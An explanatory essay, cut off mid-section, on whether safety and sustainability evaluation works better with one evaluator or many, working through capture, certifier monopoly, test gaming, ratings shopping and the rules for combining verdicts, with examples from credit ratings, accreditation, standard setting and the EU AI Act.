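# One Evaluator or Many: Capture, Monopoly and Gaming in Safety and Sustainability Ratings

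## What it means to have one evaluator or many

Buyers, investors and governments often cannot judge for themselves whether a product is safe, a company creditworthy or a forest well managed, so they rely on an outside body, called an evaluator. Raters, such as credit rating agencies, are evaluators that give a score, while certifiers, such as laboratories that test electrical plugs, give a pass or a fail. An evaluator is a single authority when only its verdict counts, either by law or because the whole market has come to use it. Evaluation is decentralised when several evaluators judge the same thing and none has the final word.

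Each arrangement has its critics. With a single evaluator, anyone who wants to sway the verdict has only one organization to influence, and no one else is in a position to catch its mistakes. Competing evaluators can confuse readers with conflicting verdicts, and they may win clients by rating them leniently.

### Why anyone relies on an evaluator

The classic explanation, Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. In the paper's worked example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and every buyer values each car at one and a half times what its owner does. If the maximum is $2,000 and the price is $1,000, owners offer only the cars worth $1,000 or less to them. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their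 owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. At a lower price, owners withdraw the better of the remaining cars, and buyers again value the average car at less than the price. This happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though an honest sale of any of them would benefit both sides.

Akerlof listed remedies such as guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains, and licences for doctors and barbers. He also warned, almost in passing, that private institutions of this kind are naturally large and that harmful concentrations of power can arise from them.

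An outside evaluator is a further remedy. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explained why the others are often not enough. Customers may never learn whether the car was to blame for brakes that wore out early, or the hospital for a bad recovery. Experience is also little help with things people buy once, such as open-heart surgery. An evaluator brings expertise, pools the experience of many customers and puts all sellers on one scale. The Chicago Board of Trade was grading wheat by 1848. In 1894 American fire underwriters set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee, and John Moody began to publish bond ratings in 1909.

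### Who writes the standard, who checks, and who accredits the checkers

Evaluation usually has three layers. Somebody writes the standard, somebody else checks products or companies against it, and an accreditation body approves and supervises the checkers. Each layer can have one organization or several, regardless of how many the others have.

Private laboratories compete to test and certify electrical equipment for American workplaces, but all those testing a product to a given standard apply the same text. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the scheme from the regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency does not develop the test standards; bodies such as the American National Standards Institute publish many of them. OSHA recognises the laboratories, audits them and makes them apply for renewal every five years. A manufacturer asks one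 or more laboratories for a quotation of time and price, and can use the mark of any laboratory that OSHA recognises for the relevant standard. OSHA declines to rank the laboratories.

Similarly, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the sole author of many management and quality standards but does not certify companies against them. External certification bodies do that, according to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page.

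Europe also has many certifiers, but it deliberately restricts the number of bodies that accredit them. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) limits each member state to one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit and separate from commercial certification. Legislators explained in the preamble that the rigour of accreditation had varied between countries without common rules. They also thought that competition between accreditors could turn accreditation into a commercial business, which would be incompatible with its role as the last level of control. Certifiers should also apply to the accreditor in their own country, which stops them from looking abroad for a more lenient one.

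European Accreditation's *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation* (2025) predicts fragmentation and "accreditation shopping" if governments allow accreditors to compete. European Accreditation's members are the national monopolies that would face this competition, and the paper offers no comparison with a country where accreditors compete, so it is better evidence of what the members fear than of what competition would do.

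Even this top layer has many accreditors worldwide, one in each country. On 1 January 2026 the two world associations of accreditors combined their work in one organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026). Its first members included 156 accreditation bodies, according to ENAC, the Spanish accreditor. In Europe the national bodies inspect one another through peer evaluation.

### How evaluation goes wrong

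An evaluator is captured when money, jobs, access or pressure bends its judgement towards the interests of those it judges, or of politicians. A restaurant inspector might be captured, for example, if she hopes to work for the chain she inspects. Dranove and Jin cite a political version of the problem, in which the benefits of a disclosure law are spread thinly over millions of consumers while the costs fall on a few sellers, who therefore have a strong reason to lobby.

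An evaluator can have monopoly power without being corrupt. If a district has only one driving-test centre, learners may wait months for a slot and pay whatever it charges, even if the examiners are honest.

Gaming means improving a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a teacher who drills a class on last year's exam questions raises the students' marks without improving their mathematics.

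Ratings shopping requires several evaluators. For example, someone selling a ring might take it to three appraisers and show the buyer only the highest valuation. Even if all three appraisers are honest, the buyer is misled because the seller has hidden the lower valuations.

In an issuer-pays system, the issuer (in finance, a company or government that sells bonds) pays the evaluator that judges it, much as a house seller might pay for the survey that the buyer will read. This creates a conflict of interest, but having buyers pay has a weakness too. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) argued that certification makes a market more transparent when sellers order it than when buyers do. Sellers use certificates to signal quality, so buyers also learn something when a seller shows none. Buyers use certificates to inspect quality, which gives the certifier a reason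 to limit transparency. This argument concerns the reasons for ordering a certificate, not whether a certifier will soften its verdict for a paying client.

### Turning several verdicts into one

Where several evaluators judge the same product, someone has to decide what their verdicts add up to. That is the combination rule, and its effect can be larger than that of the number of evaluators. The formal treatment comes from two economists. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how the structure of an organisation turns the errors of its members into errors of the whole. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the committee, which accepts a project when at least *k* of its *n* members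 do. If each member approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the committee approves with probability

h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*.

Suppose five evaluators each wrongly pass an unsafe product 10% of the time. If one pass is enough and the maker tries all five, the product is rejected only when all five catch the fault. The probability of that is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the product gets through 41% of the time. If all five must pass it, it gets through with probability 0.1^5, or one time in 100,000. If the evaluators also wrongly fail a safe product 10% of the time, a safe product is rejected one time in 100,000 when one pass is enough and 41% of the time when all five must pass it.

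| Passes required, out of five | Unsafe product gets through | Safe product rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The same five evaluators, with the same skill, can therefore let through two in five unsafe products or almost none. The second result seriously harms the makers of safe products.

The best row depends on the stakes, which Sah and Stiglitz summarise in one number, β, which is the share of bad projects times the loss from accepting one, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from accepting one. When β equals 1 and the two kinds of error are equally likely, a simple majority is best. For the five evaluators above, their condition makes a majority best for any β between one ninth and 9. From 9 to 729 the best rule is four passes, and from 729 to roughly 59,000 it is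 unanimity. Above that, even five passes would not justify a release. For example, if half of all products are unsafe and one unsafe product does a hundred times as much harm as a safe one does good, β is 100 and the best rule is four passes.

More scrutiny also costs more. Sah and Stiglitz observe that if evaluation were free, an organisation could reach perfect decisions by adding evaluators and adjusting the decision rule. The order in which tests are done affects who bears the cost. When a product must pass five tests in turn and testing stops at the first failure, an unsafe product undergoes 1.1 tests on average and a safe one 4.1.

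A rule can also become looser as the number of evaluators grows. International bank rules published by the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, use credit ratings to set a loan's risk weight, which determines how much capital the bank must hold against it. The rules forbid banks to "cherry-pick" among agencies, and when two agencies disagree, the higher weight applies. For three or more ratings, *Multiple Assessments* (2008), part of the rulebook of Bahrain's central bank, takes the two lowest weights and applies the higher of them. Ratings that imply weights of 20%, 50% and 100% therefore yield 50%. In effect, a loan needs favorable ratings from two agencies, however many have rated it. If a product likewise needs two approvals, then with the 10% error rate an unsafe one passes 1% of the time when there are two evaluators, 2.8% when there are three and 8.1% when there are five. Sah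 and Stiglitz prove that when the required number of approvals is fixed, a larger committee accepts more of what it reviews, both good and bad.

Their evaluators all want the same thing and differ only in judgement, so the analysis leaves out capture. Suppose the maker of an unsafe product has bought one of the five evaluators. Under the any-one rule, the product is certain to get through, just as it would be if the maker had bought a single authority. Under majority rule, it still needs approval from at least two of the four honest evaluators, which it gets 5.2% of the time. Under unanimity, it gets through only 0.01% of the time, but every evaluator has a veto, so a competitor who captures one can keep a safe product off the market.

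### When the evaluators make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. If all five use the same method and share its blind spot, they pass or fail a product together. An unsafe product then gets through 10% of the time under every rule in the table, and four of the five evaluators add cost without catching anything more. This is an improvement only under the any-one rule, where the figure falls from 41% to 10% because a maker gains nothing by asking another evaluator.

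Even a little overlap among evaluators greatly weakens the strictest rules. Suppose the five evaluators in effect share a single test result in one case in ten and judge independently in the rest. Unanimity then lets through 1% of unsafe products, a thousand times as many as before, while majority rule lets through 1.8%, about double.

Shared errors are a particular concern for evaluators that use AI models as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, and found that errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the two tend to err on the same cases. A second product of that other kind,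 from a different vendor, also showed correlated errors on six of seven panels of graded judgements. The researchers could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training and disagreement among the human raters whose labels were used to identify errors. Five AI judges from five companies may therefore provide a much weaker check than five independent judges would.

### Number, selection, payment and combination

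Under the EU's AI Act, there may be many certifiers, but each application gets only one attempt. For high-risk systems that need an outside check, *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the provider choose any of the notified bodies, the certifiers designated for the purpose. A public authority does the check instead for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The Commission's text of *Annex VII* adds that a provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. If all certifiers are equally strict, this rule cuts the unsafe maker's chance of passing from 41% back to 10%. If one is known to be lenient, the maker needs only one attempt, because it can choose that certifier. The Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas'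 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary.

Error rates may not stay at 10% either. The 1988 model holds them fixed, but Sah and Stiglitz had argued two years earlier that a system's structure also influences the errors its members make. A laboratory that loses clients whenever it fails their products may pass more products the next year, so it matters a great deal who chooses the laboratory and who pays it. Arithmetic cannot settle when the number of evaluators changes the quality of the verdicts and when selection, payment and the combination rule matter more. Finance, environmental labelling and AI testing have tried many mixtures of these arrangements, and their records offer evidence on this question.

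## The argument against a single evaluator

When only one evaluator's verdict counts, everyone with money at stake knows whom to win over, must pay whatever that evaluator charges, and can prepare for its particular test. Economists have modelled the bribes and the fees in detail, but their results depend on assumptions that real evaluators often don't meet. Simple arithmetic is enough to show the weakness of a fixed test.

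### Why industries out-organise the public

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the best-known economic account of capture, argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. In his account, an industry most wants the state to keep out new competitors, for example through licensing, because a cash subsidy would attract newcomers who then share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

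Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American. For most people, learning how the quotas worked would have taken time worth more than $25, and they could have acted on the knowledge only in occasional elections that also decided many other issues. The refiners knew what the quotas were worth to them and could offer a political party votes and campaign money. A politician who turned down ten such industries would face ten well-funded opponents and get little thanks from voters who had never noticed the cost.

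Stigler's best evidence concerns lorries, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across 48 states, the weight limits for four-wheel lorries were looser where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where trains carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from lorries. His test on licensed occupations was weaker. He expected large and urban occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier, but only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he conceded the results were not robust.

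An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman also takes a less absolute view, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large companies. For example, only established drug makers can easily afford the trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires. An honest and useful safety test could also favour large companies.

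Stigler's theory does not by itself favour having several evaluators. An industry that sways one agency because it is better organised than the public can sway three in the same way, especially if the same legislature funds them all. Stigler advised changing an agency's political support and no longer rewarding its commissioners for their services to the industry. These changes concern who pays and appoints the evaluator, and they apply equally to one agency or several.

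### What an evaluator has to sell

The number of evaluators matters because of what a company buys when it captures an agency. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991), it buys the agency's silence. In the paper's model, a company has either high or low costs and knows which. Congress covers the costs and would like to pay a low-cost company less. An agency investigates for Congress and sometimes finds proof of the true costs, but sometimes finds nothing. When the agency reports nothing, Congress cannot tell whether it is hiding proof. The company will therefore pay an agency that has proof of low costs to report that it found nothing.

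A safety laboratory that discovers a crack in a brake is in the same position. It can sell its silence because nobody else knows about the crack.

Congress can outbid the company by rewarding the agency for proof. Bribery is wasteful, since it risks prosecution and since favours are often worth less to an official than they cost the company. Suppose the company must spend 1 + λ to give the agency a benefit worth 1, and that it gains S if the finding stays hidden. A reward R then keeps the agency honest if

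(1 + λ) · R ≥ S.

If S is 100 and λ is 0.25, the reward must be at least 80. Congress can also reduce S by moving towards contracts that reimburse costs. The company then has less to hide, but also less reason to become efficient. No bribes are paid in the model's solution, but the threat of capture still makes the public pay for the rewards and the company's inefficiency.

Money is only one means of influence. In the 1988 version of their paper, Laffont and Tirole describe cash bribes as uncommon and jobs in the industry as more pervasive. They also list personal friendships, pressure through elected officials, and an industry's willingness not to criticise an agency that wants a quiet life. A government can influence a public body that tests AI systems in similar ways, including through the body's budget and appointments.

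A group's power in this model depends on what it wants as well as how much it can pay. Customers who would benefit from the truth gain nothing by paying the agency to hide it, so they have no influence even if they organise well. Capture therefore consists mainly of omissions, such as the fault the inspector left out of the report.

The result requires that the agency can conceal evidence but not forge it, that the company and the agency can trust each other to keep an illegal bargain, and that Congress wants what is best for the public. If an evaluator could invent faults, it could also extort money from honest companies. The model also has only one agency, so a single payment is enough to suppress the finding.

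### Dividing what the evaluators know

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting regulatory tasks among several regulators can protect against capture even when none of them is public-spirited. Each regulator has only part of the information, so it does not know how much its silence is worth to the regulated firm.

Suppose an inspector finds a fault in a chemical plant's tanks. Hiding it is worth 100 to the owner if the pipes are sound, but only 20 if the pipes are faulty too, because repairing them will close the plant anyway. An inspector who has also checked the pipes and found them sound can demand a bribe of almost 100. One who has checked only the tanks can demand no more than 20 if she wants to be sure that the owner will accept. A reward of a little over 20 is therefore enough to get her to report the fault, while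 the better-informed inspector would need about 100.

This works only if the inspector makes a "safe" offer, one the company accepts whatever its circumstances, and Laffont and Martimort limit their result to such offers. An inspector who thinks the pipes are probably sound might instead ask for 100 and risk a refusal. The inspectors must also keep their findings from each other, because if they share them, each knows as much as a single inspector who checked everything.

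Governments can also divide the work by time. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) compared one monitor who both inspects a company before any accident and investigates afterwards with two monitors who do one job each. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide, so a single monitor can hide the same total more easily by spreading it over both jobs. If the difficulty grows with the square of the payment, two payments of 50 are together half as hard to hide as one of 100. A separate investigator removes this advantage and may uncover both the neglect and the bribe. In this model the company can try to bribe either monitor, whereas earlier work relied on adding an incorruptible one.

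Hiriart and colleagues give two examples that illustrate the theory but do not test it. In Canada, the Department of Transport for many years set aviation safety rules, licensed airlines and crews, ran airports and air traffic control, and investigated accidents, including any that its own mistakes had helped cause. After concern grew about its independence, the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy instead merged an office that developed safety policy for its nuclear sites with one that oversaw safety, and Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise.

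Separation also has drawbacks. Two agencies need two sets of staff and records, and after an accident officials at each can argue that the other should have caught the fault. Under the old Canadian arrangement, it was clear which department was responsible. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) used a related model and found that a second regulator reduces the excess profit a company makes from its private information, but also makes production less efficient.

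### The price of a false pass

When several evaluators judge the same product, the rule for combining their verdicts determines how many of them a company has to bribe. Suppose a manufacturer gains 100 from a false pass, and no evaluator will risk its reputation for less than 40. Bribing a single evaluator costs 40, which leaves the manufacturer with 60. If three evaluators must all pass the product, the bribes come to 120 and the fraud is not worth attempting. If a pass from any one of the three is enough, the cost is 40 again.

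The gap widens if some evaluators are easier to corrupt than others. If corrupting three evaluators costs 15, 40 and 90, a manufacturer that needs a pass from all three must pay 145. If it needs only one pass, it pays 15. A single evaluator drawn at random from the three would cost 48 on average, so having more evaluators makes a false pass cheaper when any one pass is enough.

Unanimity protects the public here because each of the three evaluators has its own 40 to lose. A government with 120 to spend on rewards for honesty would get the same protection by offering it all to one evaluator. A monopolist may already stand to lose that much in future business. Strausz (2004) concluded in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* that honest certification favours monopoly for this reason.

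Influencing three evaluators may also be easier than it appears. If one foundation funds all of them, a company only has to win over the foundation. If their staff all hope for jobs at the same few companies, those companies influence all three evaluators without paying any of them. And if the evaluators share a method, they miss the same problems.

Requiring every evaluator's approval also lets corrupt officials hold up honest companies. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, linked very high corruption to weak governments that do not control their agencies. In their model, as Hiriart and colleagues describe it, several officials each set a bribe without regard to the others, and together they ask for too much.

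Suppose companies need a permit for projects whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A single corrupt official makes the most money by charging 50, and half the projects go ahead. If three officials must all sign and they set their prices separately, each charges 25, so the total rises to 75 and only a quarter of the projects go ahead. Together the three collect less than the single official did, because each ignores the business the other two lose when they raise their own price. If any one signature were enough, the three would undercut one another and honest companies would pay little, but dishonest companies would also get false passes cheaply.

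Hiriart and colleagues reply that this result may hold where institutions are weak, but that it assumes the sums at stake are fixed and leaves out what governments can do to limit bribery. The case for requiring several approvals is therefore strongest where courts and auditors already restrain officials.

### A monopoly on certificates

An evaluator with no rivals may serve buyers badly even if nobody can bribe it. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

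Suppose the quality of sellers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a product of quality 0.7 is worth 0.7 to buyers and nothing to its seller. Only the seller knows a product's quality. The certifier charges everyone the same fee and sets its standard so low that every product passes. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless. Certified products have an average quality of one half, so buyers pay one half for them. Every seller can then get one half with a certificate and nothing without one, so every seller will pay any fee up to one half.

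The certifier can collect almost all of the products' value while telling buyers nothing. Without a certifier, buyers would still have paid one half, and the sellers would have kept it.

A monopolist that charged a flat fee and honestly revealed each product's quality would earn much less than one selling the uninformative certificate. In Strausz's version of this market, uncertified products sell for their average quality. At a fee of p, a seller with quality 2p is just willing to pay, because it keeps 2p − p = p with a certificate and would sell for p, the average uncertified quality, without one. Sellers with higher quality also pay, so a fraction 1 − 2p of sellers buy certificates. If testing costs nothing, revenue of p(1 − 2p) peaks at a fee of one quarter, when half the sellers pay. The monopolist then earns one eighth per seller in the market, compared with one half from the uninformative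 certificate.

The example depends heavily on buyers presuming that uncertified products are worthless. Buyers have some reason to distrust a seller who shows no certificate, but when every seller pays for one, no uncertified products reach the market, so buyers can't find out whether they are right. If buyers instead presumed that uncertified products were average, sellers would have no reason to buy a certificate that every product gets.

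The secrecy also depends on the flat fee. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, proved that a monopolist can earn the same profit with full disclosure if the fee rises with the grade. In the example, it would charge a seller of quality 0.7 almost 0.7 and a seller of quality 0.2 almost 0.2, so fees across all sellers would again average about one half. Buyers would learn each seller's quality, and the certifier would still take nearly all the money. The result about the monopolist's power over price is therefore more robust than the result about its secrecy.

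Fees that rise with the grade reward a certifier for inflating grades, which is why regulators proposed flat fees for credit rating agencies after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Pollrich and Strausz assume honest grading, so they do not address this danger, but they show that a flat-fee rule can make a monopolist less informative without reducing its profits.

One advantage of an uninformative certificate, as *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out, is that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. In the example, quality is fixed and every product sells anyway, so the certifier only moves money from sellers to itself. But when sellers can choose the quality of their products and must spend money to improve it, a certificate that everyone gets gives them no reason to do so. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*,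 found that a certifier in such a market does raise quality, but not as much as fully informed buyers would.

Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose a rival enters and reveals exact quality for a fee of 0.1. A seller of quality 0.9 keeps 0.8 by switching, compared with almost nothing at the old certifier. If the old certifier also cuts its fee to 0.1, this seller still keeps only 0.4 there, because buyers pay one half for everything it certifies. The best sellers leave first, and the market for the old certificate then collapses as Akerlof's used-car market did.

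For this to happen, buyers must understand what each certificate means, and the rival must report quality truthfully. Even then, competition may not lead to full disclosure. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) models certifiers that compete on both fees and strictness. In the model, the leading certifier sets a high standard and its follower sets the minimum standard, so buyers learn which of two groups a product belongs to but not its exact quality.

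### One known test

A company that can learn to beat the test does not need to corrupt the evaluator. Suppose again that a manufacturer gains 100 from a pass. Making the product safe costs 90 and ensures that it passes any test, while learning to beat one known test costs 60. The manufacturer games the test because doing so yields a profit of 40, while real safety yields 10. If the product must also pass a second, unrelated test that costs another 60 to beat, gaming both tests costs 120, so making the product safe is the cheaper way to pass.

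| Tests the manufacturer faces | Best profit from gaming | Profit from real safety |
|---|---|---|
| One known test | 40 | 10 |
| Two unrelated tests, both required | −20 | 10 |
| Two similar tests, both required | 20 | 10 |
| Two unrelated tests, either one enough | 40 | 10 |
| One of two unrelated tests, drawn at random | −10 | 10 |

The two similar tests share a method, so learning to beat the second costs only 20 more, and gaming is profitable again. Similarly, the private laboratories that test electrical equipment for American workplaces all apply the same published standard, so manufacturers have only one standard to game.

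The random draw deters gaming even though only one test is run. A manufacturer that prepares for one of the two tests has only an even chance of facing that test, so it spends 60 for an expected gain of 50. A single evaluator can arrange such a draw, and Hiriart and colleagues note that regulators of risky activities often use random on-site inspections. Gaming is therefore an argument against a fixed test, and against a single evaluator only if that evaluator would change its tests more slowly than several would.

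Variety also becomes less effective over time if the tests stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer submits a new product every year for ten years and can keep using what it learns about each test. Beating both of the unrelated tests costs 120 once, while making ten safe products costs 900. To make safety more profitable, the evaluator would need a pool of at least 16 unrelated tests, or it would have to keep replacing old tests with new ones.

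When tests are unpredictable, even honest manufacturers cannot check in advance that they will pass, and buyers cannot easily compare products that faced different tests. Secrecy also gives the evaluator's staff something to sell. In the example with a random draw, a manufacturer that learns in advance which test is coming can prepare for that one alone and raise its profit from 10 to 40, so it would pay up to 30 for the tip.

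## The argument against competing evaluators

Having several evaluators makes bribery and gaming harder only when a company needs approval from more than one of them. In many markets, the company instead chooses which evaluators to hire and which verdicts to publish. Lizzeri's argument that competition leads an exact certificate to displace an uninformative one also depends on buyers understanding what each certificate means. If some buyers do not, or if sharing the market leaves each evaluator with little future business to protect, adding a second evaluator can make matters worse.

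### Honest ratings, selectively published

Ratings can mislead buyers even if every rater is honest. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled a bond issuer that sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable one before auctioning the bonds. Each rating is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero, but the highest of several such ratings is usually too high.

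How far the highest rating overstates the truth depends on the number of ratings and on the standard deviation of their errors, which measures how far a single rating typically is from the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of two ratings is too high by 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations on average.

| Ratings obtained | Average overstatement by the highest | Error left after a buyer corrects for it | Error of the average of all ratings |
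|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

These figures are in standard deviations of a single rating's error, so the overstatement is larger for things that are harder to rate. Suppose a bond is worth 100. If it is a plain loan to a well-known company, raters might typically miss by 1, and the highest of three ratings would overstate its value by 0.85 on average. If it is a bundle of thousands of mortgages, they might miss by 10, and the highest rating would overstate its value by 8.5.

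Complexity also gives the issuer a reason to shop for ratings. Suppose each extra rating costs 2 in fees and delay, and buyers believe whatever rating they see. For the plain loan, a second rating raises the expected price by only 0.56, so the issuer gets just one. For the mortgages, a second rating adds 5.6, a third adds 2.8 and a fourth adds 1.8, so an issuer that decides in advance how many to get will choose three.

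Skreta and Veldkamp used this reasoning to explain why ratings became inflated when they did, before the financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, and upgrades had long outnumbered downgrades, so the payment model alone could not explain the timing. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that shopping for ratings became worthwhile once the assets were complex enough for honest raters to disagree. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

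Raters that share a method tend to make the same errors. This makes five evaluators a weak check, but it also limits how much an issuer gains by shopping among them. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the overstatement is half as large as in the table.

A buyer who knows that the issuer obtained three ratings and published the best can correct for this by subtracting 0.85 standard deviations. The corrected figure is more accurate than one honest rating, because the highest rating is evidence about all three. Publishing only the best rating harms buyers who take it at face value and those who cannot tell whether the issuer asked one agency or five.

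### When investors trust what they read

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market with trusting and sophisticated investors. Trusting investors accept ratings at face value. They might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out. Sophisticated investors, such as hedge funds, understand what raters and issuers stand to gain. In the model, half of all investments are good and half are bad. Investors want two units of a good investment but only one unit of a bad or unrated investment. The issuer sees each rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it.

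If raters are honest and right 80% of the time, a single rater gives a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time. With two raters, the investment gets at least one good rating 36% of the time, and the issuer can hide a bad one. Trusting investors then buy two units at a high price. Sophisticated investors infer that the hidden rating was bad, find the price too high and buy nothing, even when the investment is good and the hidden rating was wrong. The second rater's information is wasted, and Bolton and colleagues prove that under their assumptions an honest monopoly produces more total benefit than an honest duopoly.

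Those assumptions include a large share of trusting investors. Suppose every investor would pay 21 for one unit of an unrated investment, and a trusting investor would pay 15 each for two units with a good rating. The issuer can earn 21 from every investor or 30 from every trusting one, so it targets trusting investors only if they make up more than 70% of the market. The share varies with the numbers, but the assumptions always imply a trusting majority. The result therefore has little bearing on a market in which most buyers are experts.

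Raters in the model can also lie. A rater that inflates its verdict on a bad investment is exposed if the investment defaults, and then loses its future profits. It therefore lies when the fee exceeds those profits multiplied by the chance of default. With future profits of 100 and a 10% chance of default, it lies for any fee above 10. A rival reduces the incentive to lie by lowering the fee, since a second good rating adds less than the first. But it also leaves each rater with less future business to lose, which increases the incentive.

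If the lower fee matters more, competition can make raters honest, and an honest duopoly is better than a lying monopoly. In a two-period version of the model, however, the two effects cancel out, so raters lie under the same conditions whether there are one or two of them, and a monopoly never does worse than a duopoly. When raters lie, the market would be better off without them. The case against competition thus depends partly on how a rival changes raters' honesty, and the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency, offers some evidence on this.

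### Choosing a friendly judge

A company can also go straight to the evaluator most likely to favour it, rather than collecting verdicts and hiding the bad ones. Lawyers call this forum shopping when a litigant picks a sympathetic court. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how a sponsor, such as a company that wants an industry to adopt its technology, chooses a certifier. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the sponsor's proposal, but its endorsement persuades more users.

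Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set the model out in symbols. Users gain a + b + c from adopting the technology, where a is its publicly known value, b is a hidden part that only the certifier can assess, and c is the value of any concessions, such as lower royalties on the sponsor's patents. The certifier endorses the proposal if

a + b + c + α · π ≥ 0,

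where π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to it. A certifier with a high α will endorse a technology that harms users if the sponsor gains enough.

Suppose phone makers are considering a new charging connector. Its known effects would cost them 10, and its hidden effects could be worth anything from −50 to 50, with every value equally likely. They will follow an endorsement if they expect at least to break even. A certifier that accepts net losses of up to 40 endorses the connector whenever the hidden effects are worth more than −30. When it endorses, the hidden effects are worth 10 on average, which exactly offsets the known cost. If the certifier were any more lenient, the phone makers would ignore it.

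| Known value to users | Loss the most lenient credible certifier overlooks | Chance of endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 40 | 80% |
| −25 | 25 | 50% |
| −40 | 10 | 20% |

A sponsor with a strong proposal can therefore persuade users with a lenient certifier's endorsement, while one with a weak proposal needs a strict certifier. If the proposal's known value is −60, no endorsement is enough, because even the best hidden value would leave it 10 short of what users require. The sponsor must then also make concessions.

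No one is fooled in this example, but users gain nothing on average because the sponsor always picks the most lenient certifier they will tolerate. If a single authority endorsed only what benefits users, the connector with a known value of −10 would pass 40% of the time, half as often as when the sponsor chooses the certifier, and users would gain 20 on average when it passed. Letting sponsors choose may still do no harm to the combined welfare of sponsors and users. Lerner and Tirole found that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the standard is attractive.

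Chiao and colleagues checked the model against nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. The organisations friendlier to sponsors asked for fewer concessions, and sponsors in mature fields, where proposals are presumably stronger, tended to use friendlier organisations. The link between friendliness and concessions was weaker where sponsors had few organisations to choose from, as the model also predicts. These correlations between the organisations' rules and their fields suggest that sponsors choose organisations much as the model predicts, but users might still give a lenient endorsement more credit than it deserves.

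### Less future business to protect

A certifier tempted by a bribe has to weigh it against the fees it will lose if buyers stop trusting it. Strausz based his conclusion that honest certification favours monopoly on this comparison. In his model a new seller arrives in each period with a product whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the certifier can offer to sell a forged certificate of top quality. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product, and they never again believe a certifier that lied. The certifier stays honest only if

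δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)].

Here p is the certifier's fee, c is the cost of an honest test, and λ is the value to the certifier of a bribe of 1. λ may be less than 1 if the bribe has to be paid indirectly. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period, so it is close to 1 for a patient certifier.

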